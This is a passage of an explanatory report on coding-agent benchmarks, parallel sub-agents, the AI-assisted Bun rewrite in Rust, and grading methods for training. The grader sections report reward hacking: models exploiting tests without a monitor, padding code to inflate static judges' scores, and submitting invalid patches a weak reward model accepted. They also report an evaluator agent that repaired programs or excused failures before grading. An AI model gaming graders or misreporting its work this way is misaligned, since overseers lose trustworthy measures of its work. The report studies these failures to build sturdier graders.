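| ProgramBench (200 tasks) | A program it can run but not read, with its documentation | Whether the new program behaves like the original |
| NL2Repo (104 tasks) | A written specification of a Python library, with examples | Whether the library's functions work when called |
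| LoopsBench (112 tasks) | A project made of units of work that depend on each other | Each unit separately |

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The agent chooses the programming language and the design. If the documentation is unclear, it can run the original program to see how it behaves, so in principle it can discover anything the tests check. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task, and the best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

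The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, so passing all of them is a very demanding standard, and average scores show progress better. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol passed 79.5% of the tests on 30 random ProgramBench tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed 90.7% on ten. Even when a program passes 90% of its tests, the ones it fails can still cover a feature that users depend on.

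An agent working on NL2Repo has no original program to run, so it can check its work only against the text it was given. When the benchmark was released, the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides its tasks into more than 5,300 units, about 47 per task. In the scheduling program, storing durations might be one unit, and showing them in the web form might be another that depends on it. Testing the units separately can show where a long project began to fail, whereas ProgramBench's tests run only the finished program.

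Scores also depend on the setup. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild 522 Python packages from their public interfaces, on a scale where an empty package scores 0 and the original scores 1. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-terra, scored 0.318, and the average score fell tenfold from the smallest packages to the largest. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.237 here but 75.3 on NL2Repo, a gap that is hard to explain unless the tasks or the scaffold made a big difference. Giving GPT-5.6-terra a library of tested components to adapt raised its score to 0.513.

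### Dividing the work among agents

Claude Code, Codex and similar products let a main agent start sub-agents that work on parts of a task at the same time. This should help more with building a whole program than with making a small fix, because there is more work to divide.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 354 tasks with and without sub-agents. The table shows the share of tasks fully solved in each condition.

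| Benchmark | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Kimi Code (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| NL2Repo | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| LoopsBench | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

Sub-agents helped most consistently on LoopsBench, where they also raised all three products' pass rates on individual tests by 3 to 6 points. LoopsBench has only 28 tasks, though, so Claude Code's 14-point gain represents just four tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are short, sub-agents left Codex's score unchanged and lowered the other two products' scores by 18 and 24 points. Overall, sub-agents multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3 and usually made the work slower.

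Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and found coordination failures in 650 of them. In one, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes, the main agent gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all to finish. It assumed they had two hours, and time ran out before it could combine and test their work. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, the main agent assigned five parts of a library but not the core module, and the result passed no tests. Sub-agents also overwrote each other's files. Uncoordinated changes to the same or related files made up 26.5% of the failures.

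The time limits probably make sub-agents look worse than they would in normal use. On ProgramBench, Claude Code passed less than 2% of the tests with or without sub-agents, and its runs averaged almost 39 minutes. Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four hours, and their Opus 5.5 runs passed over 90%. The model and tasks differed too, but a gap that large suggests many of the shorter runs ended before the agent had a working program.

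Lyu and colleagues let the agent decide when to stop within the four hours, but still found only small gains. The table compares a single agent with a main agent that could use sub-agents.

| Model and benchmark | Tests passed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% → 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% → 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% → 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 |
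| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% → 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 |

The costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for all three models, so they compare token use. More than half of the largest gain came from a single task. Two runs with the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a user who tried both methods once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why sub-agents sometimes helped

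On hard ProgramBench tasks, much of the benefit of using sub-agents seems to have come from extra checking. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, it tended to stop right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, a database tool, its checks never connected to a database. On atlas, another database tool, it stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, compared with 77% when it used sub-agents.

Lyu and colleagues then told a single agent, in one sentence, to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code and to check every behaviour it recorded. This raised the score on atlas to 75%. Over the hard tasks, the average gain was 6.7 points, close to the 8.8 points from sub-agents, but the median gain was only 1.3, so most of the average gain came from a few tasks. The instruction did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping and scored 88% on atlas when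 working alone.

Making an agent continue prevents it from stopping early, but it can then get stuck reworking the same code, as single agents sometimes did in runs of up to 20 hours. On delta, a program for displaying changes between files, GPT-6.1 Sol resumed an old conversation and spent an hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later, the code still passed the same tests. Sessions that started from the same code with an empty conversation gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. In all six such comparisons, the fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour, though the final scores were usually close.

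Sub-agents also divided the code more. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while a main agent with sub-agents wrote 22 files and finished 16 points higher. But on solar, a compiler, the run with sub-agents finished 20 points lower. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and missed the mistake.

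These long runs with sub-agents cost an average of about $500, compared with under $20 for an ordinary run. Most of the difference comes from the agent working for hours after it would otherwise have stopped. Even without sub-agents, single agents' long runs on the same three tasks cost $128 to $435.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs and packages JavaScript software. Its developers had written it mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but switching meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that this would take a small team a full year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using Claude Code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude,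 so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the rules in a guide. Other agents traced how long the program needed each piece of stored data. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated it, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers started in separate conversations, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found that the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using, a mistake the compiler had accepted.

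The first full run failed within minutes because agents working in the same folder were undoing each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. None of the code worked when the agents finished the translation. They spent the following days fixing compiler errors, then individual commands, then failing tests, while Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

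By 19 July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version of Bun running inside Claude Code, and therefore on millions of devices, although it had not yet appeared in a regular numbered release.

### Why Bun and the low benchmark scores are compatible

The agents that ported Bun had far more help than agents get on most benchmark tasks, even though the port's size makes it look harder. The Zig code already contained most of the design decisions, and Sumner chose to keep the same structure, so an agent could translate one file and a reviewer could compare it with the original. On ProgramBench, by contrast, the agent can see only how the original program behaves and has to come up with the design itself. Similarly, Opus 5 solved far more LoLBench tasks when it received an outline of the solution.

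Bun also had a test suite with about a million assertions (individual checks), written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The agents could run them, read the failures and try again. In ProgramBench and NL2Repo the tests are hidden, so the agent has to decide when it has finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol often misjudged this.

The port also had more time and supervision than a benchmark run. A benchmark usually gives an agent a few hours and grades whatever exists at the end, so the collision between agents could have ended a run there, but Sumner noticed it and changed the process. An existing program to copy helps in other cases too. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, using the established compiler GCC as a reference.

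A rewrite that takes 11 days avoids one of the usual problems, because the old version has little time to change. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, developers on longer rewrites keep adding features to the old version while the new one is under way, so a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

Bun is also a single project that someone chose to write about because it worked, while a benchmark score includes every failure. The project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge translation under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed.

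The port also provides little evidence about the kind of deterioration SlopCodeBench measures, because it had one fixed target and the agents inherited a structure that people had designed. Sumner plans to make the code more like ordinary Rust over time and reduce its use of `unsafe`, a keyword that lets code bypass some of the compiler's memory checks. The Bun team will have to do that while adding features and fixing bugs.

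## Graders that look beyond tests

When Sumner began to port Bun, its tests already contained about a million assertions. A new program has no such tests, and even an excellent test suite can't show whether a web page looks right or whether the agent understood what the user meant. AI developers have therefore tried other graders, including language models with checklists, browsers that click through a page, users' reactions, and agents that inspect and run the finished program.

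*The Verification Horizon* sets three criteria for any of these. A grader should be cheap enough to score the huge number of attempts that training needs (scalability). Its scores should reflect what the user wanted, beyond the narrow part that is easy to check (faithfulness). And they should stay reliable while an improving model trains against them (robustness). According to the paper, most existing graders meet only two:

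| Grader | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Resistant to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | only a thin layer of it | relatively |
| Language models as judges | yes | yes | no |
| Expert review | no | yes | yes |

Tests take little compute to run, but someone first has to get the project working, and this often fails. Tests are also easy to exploit in some settings. The Qwen team's model exploited them when it was trained without a monitor.

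Experts don't always agree on what a project requires either. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had already merged. The claim that expert review can't scale is better supported, since FrontierCode's developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Model judges are the hardest to classify, because their faithfulness depends on what they can see. The paper sets no threshold for meeting a criterion, so its count of two is a judgement about trade-offs rather than a measurement.

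### A checklist scored from code and screenshots

The Qwen team grades web pages with a rubric, a checklist of separate requirements. A language model reads the page's source code, looks at screenshots and scores each item from 0 to 10, so it doesn't have to judge the whole page from one overall impression. Across 671 tasks, the checklists averaged 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concerned function and 19% content, and the rest covered appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

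The team compared these scores with human judgements of pages made by eight models. The ranges below cover two versions of the judge's instructions.

| Judge model | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40.4% to 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2% to 36.1% |

The rank correlation compares a judge's ordering of the eight models with people's. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which shows how many of the 28 pairs of models the judge ordered as people did. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by 28. The values of 0.714 and 0.786 correspond to 24 and 25 pairs in the same order, so the second judge's apparent advantage is a difference of one pair.

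An individual comparison is a verdict on which of two models made the better page for one task. There are probably three possible verdicts, since two pages can tie, so agreement of 40% isn't necessarily worse than chance. (The paper doesn't explain how it counts ties.) Suppose people prefer model A's page on 40% of tasks, prefer model B's on 25% and call the other 35% ties. If the judge gives the three verdicts in the same proportions, but regardless of people's verdict on each task, it agrees with people on 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.35² = 34.5% of tasks. Yet over the roughly 560 comparisons per pair of models, the judge and people would both almost certainly rank A above B.

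A judge can therefore rank models well even if its verdicts on single tasks are nearly useless. Such a judge may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it is a poor basis for training, which compares several attempts by the same model at the same task. Random errors average out in training too, but only if the judge's individual verdicts are right more often than chance.

The two judge models agreed with each other more than with people. They put 27 of the 28 pairs in the same order, and changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning never changed either model's ranking. This makes the scores repeatable, but two models from the same family may also make the same mistakes.

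Screenshots and source code also don't show what happens when someone uses the page. In the scheduling program, a Save button could look right and have a plausible function written for it, but do nothing because the agent attached the function to the wrong element.

### A judge that uses the page

The Qwen team's interactive judge would have a good chance of finding that fault, because it runs the page in a live browser. A planning model reads the task and a description of the page's elements, then writes a complete list of actions, such as filling in the form and clicking Save. A program carries them out and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages. A judge model scores samples from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than having an agent choose them one at a time. But because the plan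 is fixed, if an unexpected dialog covers the Save button, the remaining clicks may test nothing.

The team trained a model against this judge and against two static ones. With the static judges, the model learned to write increasingly long styling and script code, which inflated its scores. With the interactive judge, the length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. Code for a broken feature can score well with a judge that only reads it, but it won't do anything in the browser. But the interactive judge also reads the source code, so padding could still affect its scores.

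In another experiment, the team used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples for an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark scored by people, and from 1509 to 1545 on QwenWebBench, which uses chess-style ratings. The gain on the human-scored benchmark is better evidence, because in its reliability tests the team scores QwenWebBench with the same interactive judge. In those tests, scoring the same recordings five times gave ratings up to 26 points apart. Giving the planner the checklist raised the ratings of both tested models by about 15 points, so a rating depends partly on where the judge clicks.

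### What users' replies reveal

The person who asked for the work usually knows best whether it is what they wanted. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous work. Telling the assistant to go ahead with its plan counts as positive, and complaining that a fix had no effect counts as negative. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, with satisfied users mostly just asking for the next thing.

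Ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations teaches the model to copy everything, including work that users rejected. Leaving the rejected work out made the model worse, lowering its average on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because rejected work still contains many sensible steps. The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, instead pushes the model away from it. For the assistant's response to each request, it calculates

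r = Σ log(p_new / p_old)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response, p_new is the probability the model now gives a token, and p_old is the probability it gave before this training. Training raises r for responses that users approved and lowers it for those they rejected. The model still copies the neutral ones.

Span-KTO raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8%, and on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, from 14.8% to 28.1%. These results come from the best saved version of each model and depend on tuning. At its best setting, Span-KTO averaged 47.8% on the three SWE-bench benchmarks, but doubling the strength of the preference signal reduced the average to 43.8%, only 2 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

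Users can also be unfair, for example when they blame the assistant for following their own instructions. The labelling model classified 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable and about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfair. But the team had removed most of the tool output from the transcripts, so the model often couldn't check whether the code had failed.

Missing feedback is probably a bigger problem. A neutral reply may come from a satisfied user or from one who hasn't found the bug yet, and users don't complain about flaws they never see, such as a duplicated table of time units.

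In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at what happened to code after an agent wrote it. They divided conversations with the OpenHands agent into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's finished response. They could link only 6% of the segments to a pull request with a known outcome, and for 4% they could calculate code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. Survival is a more precise measure than whether the code was merged, because users may rewrite the agent's work before merging it, but code also survives when nobody checks it.

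To make use of the other segments, the researchers had a language model label each one for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo the work. They then trained a smaller model, a critic, to predict these labels and the outcome. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing on real work, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. AUC is the chance that a critic scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training on which patches pass tests apparently didn't help these critics predict which code users would keep.

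### An agent that runs the finished program

When an agent builds a whole program from a specification, users may take weeks to find the program's faults, and a fixed set of tests may not suit the design the agent chose. For such programs, the Qwen team has another agent turn the specification into a checklist, inspect the code, write and run its own tests, and give an overall score out of 10. The team compared these scores with results from NL2Repo's hidden tests.

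Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a library that failed to import. In some runs, the evaluator repaired the program before grading it, or excused a failed test by arguing that the program's different behaviour was acceptable. Improving the instructions raised how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four attempts from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding still more rules lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best as the evaluator, at 70.4%, but programs that it gave at least 8, the mark for acceptable work, passed only 61.5% of their hidden tests on average.

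To see whether such scores help training, the team had an in-house model write 19,050 programs and then grade them itself. It fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which had scored 11.41, on three selections of this work:

| Training data | Programs | After 150 steps | After 300 | After about 450 | After 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Programs scored 8 or more | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
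| All programs | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

With equal amounts of data, selecting examples with the evaluator added 1.9 points by the end of training. Training on all the examples took longer but scored higher. The 1.9-point gain is no larger than the swings within a single run, since the model trained on all the examples lost 2 points between steps 300 and 450 and then gained 3.6. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator chooses better examples, and it gives no reason to discard the rest when there is enough computing time to train on them.

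### Grading patches without running them

Some graders for repository tasks avoid running the code altogether. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the repository and write a rubric for each issue. The rubric covers which parts of the code should change, what the issue requires, what the patch must leave alone and how the code should behave. A language model then marks each item as met or not from the patch alone. With weights w of 1 to 3 and marks s of 0 or 1, the score is

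S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

These scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks resolved when each method chose one of 16 attempts.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Language model judging each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Repository-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
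| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved about 60% of the possible gain over a random choice, and did better than tests written by an agent. It also gave low scores to some patches that passed the hidden tests. GPT-5 reviewed such cases in a sample of 100 tasks and classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, for example when the patch missed the root cause. It classed the rest as unhelpful, for example when the rubric required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so human reviewers might have divided the cases differently.

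Other rubrics grade how the agent worked as well as its patch. Those in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) can specify which files are relevant and how many steps are reasonable. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses task-specific rubrics to judge unfinished attempts. Rubrics like these may penalise an agent that reaches a good fix in an unexpected way.

A reward model predicts success directly, without a checklist. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on attempts that tests had labelled as resolved or unresolved. It takes the whole rollout as input, and its score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes" rather than "no".

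While developing it, they compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, raising the resolved rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Only the first worked for reinforcement learning. Training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Picking the best attempt requires only the top score to be right, but training uses all of them. The second model's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times less well calibrated. (In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are successful.)

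The finished reward model had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models. An agent trained with both the reward model and tests scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with tests alone. The difference is only 15 tasks, but the agent trained with both also did better on the four other benchmarks tried. An agent trained with the reward model alone improved quickly at first, then fell behind the agent trained with both.

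An agent can also exploit a weak reward model. Sun and colleagues found that their best simulated test runner predicted the real result 77% of the time, even with the reference patch to compare against. When they trained an agent against a less accurate version, which predicted results without reasoning first, the agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the model accepted.

The AUC figures come from different attempts, so they can't be used to rank these graders. They also measure agreement with tests, so a grader with a perfect AUC of 1 would repeat all of the tests' false rejections and false acceptances. For example, it would reject code that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, which no issue mentioned.

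### Partial credit for each requirement

A weighted rubric gives some credit for each requirement met, unlike the all-or-nothing rule, which *SWE-Master* (2026) states formally. Partial credit helps distinguish a nearly finished patch from an empty one.

Suppose the scheduling program needs a spreadsheet export. The rubric gives 1 point for a button, 2 for choosing which jobs to export, 3 for writing the file and 1 for documentation. An attempt that does everything except the documentation scores 6/7, or 0.86. An attempt that does everything except write the file scores 4/7, or 0.57, although nobody can export anything with it.

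Unusable patches also receive credit in practice. The failing patches that Raghavendra and colleagues graded often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. They did particularly well on items such as not weakening tests and avoiding unnecessary renaming, most of which an empty patch would also satisfy.

In training, partial credit matters most when every attempt fails, since all-or-nothing scoring then teaches the model nothing. If seven of eight failed attempts score 0.4 and the other scores 0.5, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +2.65, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The attempt would get the same advantage if it were the group's only success under all-or-nothing scoring. This is useful if the extra 0.1 comes from code that a working export needs, but training would reinforce a better help page just as strongly.

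Choosing sensible weights is difficult. *The Verification Horizon* argues that its evaluator's overall score is a better guide than the unweighted share of checklist items passed, because some items matter more than others. In the paper's results, however, the unweighted share tracked the hidden tests more closely for the first three versions of the instructions, and the overall score did so for the last two.

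A safer design makes the essential requirements a condition for further credit, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends basing rewards on running the code wherever possible and, ideally, adding credit for secondary qualities only once the code works. Fragments then earn nothing, but the model again learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Shum and colleagues compromise by using a reward-model score s between 0 and 1. A patch that passes the tests earns 1 + s, and a finished patch that fails earns s. A failing patch can't earn more than a passing one, but failed attempts can still get different rewards.

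### Changing the grader without losing the comparison

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed grader can keep guiding a model that keeps improving, so developers have to improve the two together. Its experiments support part of this. Models learned to exploit the static judges, and replacing those with a judge that used the page helped. The team also kept updating its monitor for shortcuts, but it compared the updated monitor only with having no monitor. It didn't test a monitor that was never updated, so we can't tell how much the updates contributed.

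A changing grader makes progress hard to measure. If one year's agent scores 60 with one judge and the next year's scores 70 with another, the difference could come from the agents, the judges or both. The company that runs a model judge may also withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by using separate graders for training and measurement. They can revise the training grader whenever a model finds a loophole, and check each revision against a fixed set of human judgements so that it doesn't drift from what people want. The second grader, which isn't used in training, can stay the same from one model to the next.

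The second grader will also need replacing eventually, as SWE-bench Verified did. Its maintainers can then publish a new version and regrade the old patches with it, as Yu, Cao and colleagues did with their stricter tests. Because the patches are the same, any change in the score comes from the grader. Evaluators can regrade any saved patch or web page, but checking for copied fixes also requires the agent's commands, so evaluators have to keep complete rollouts.
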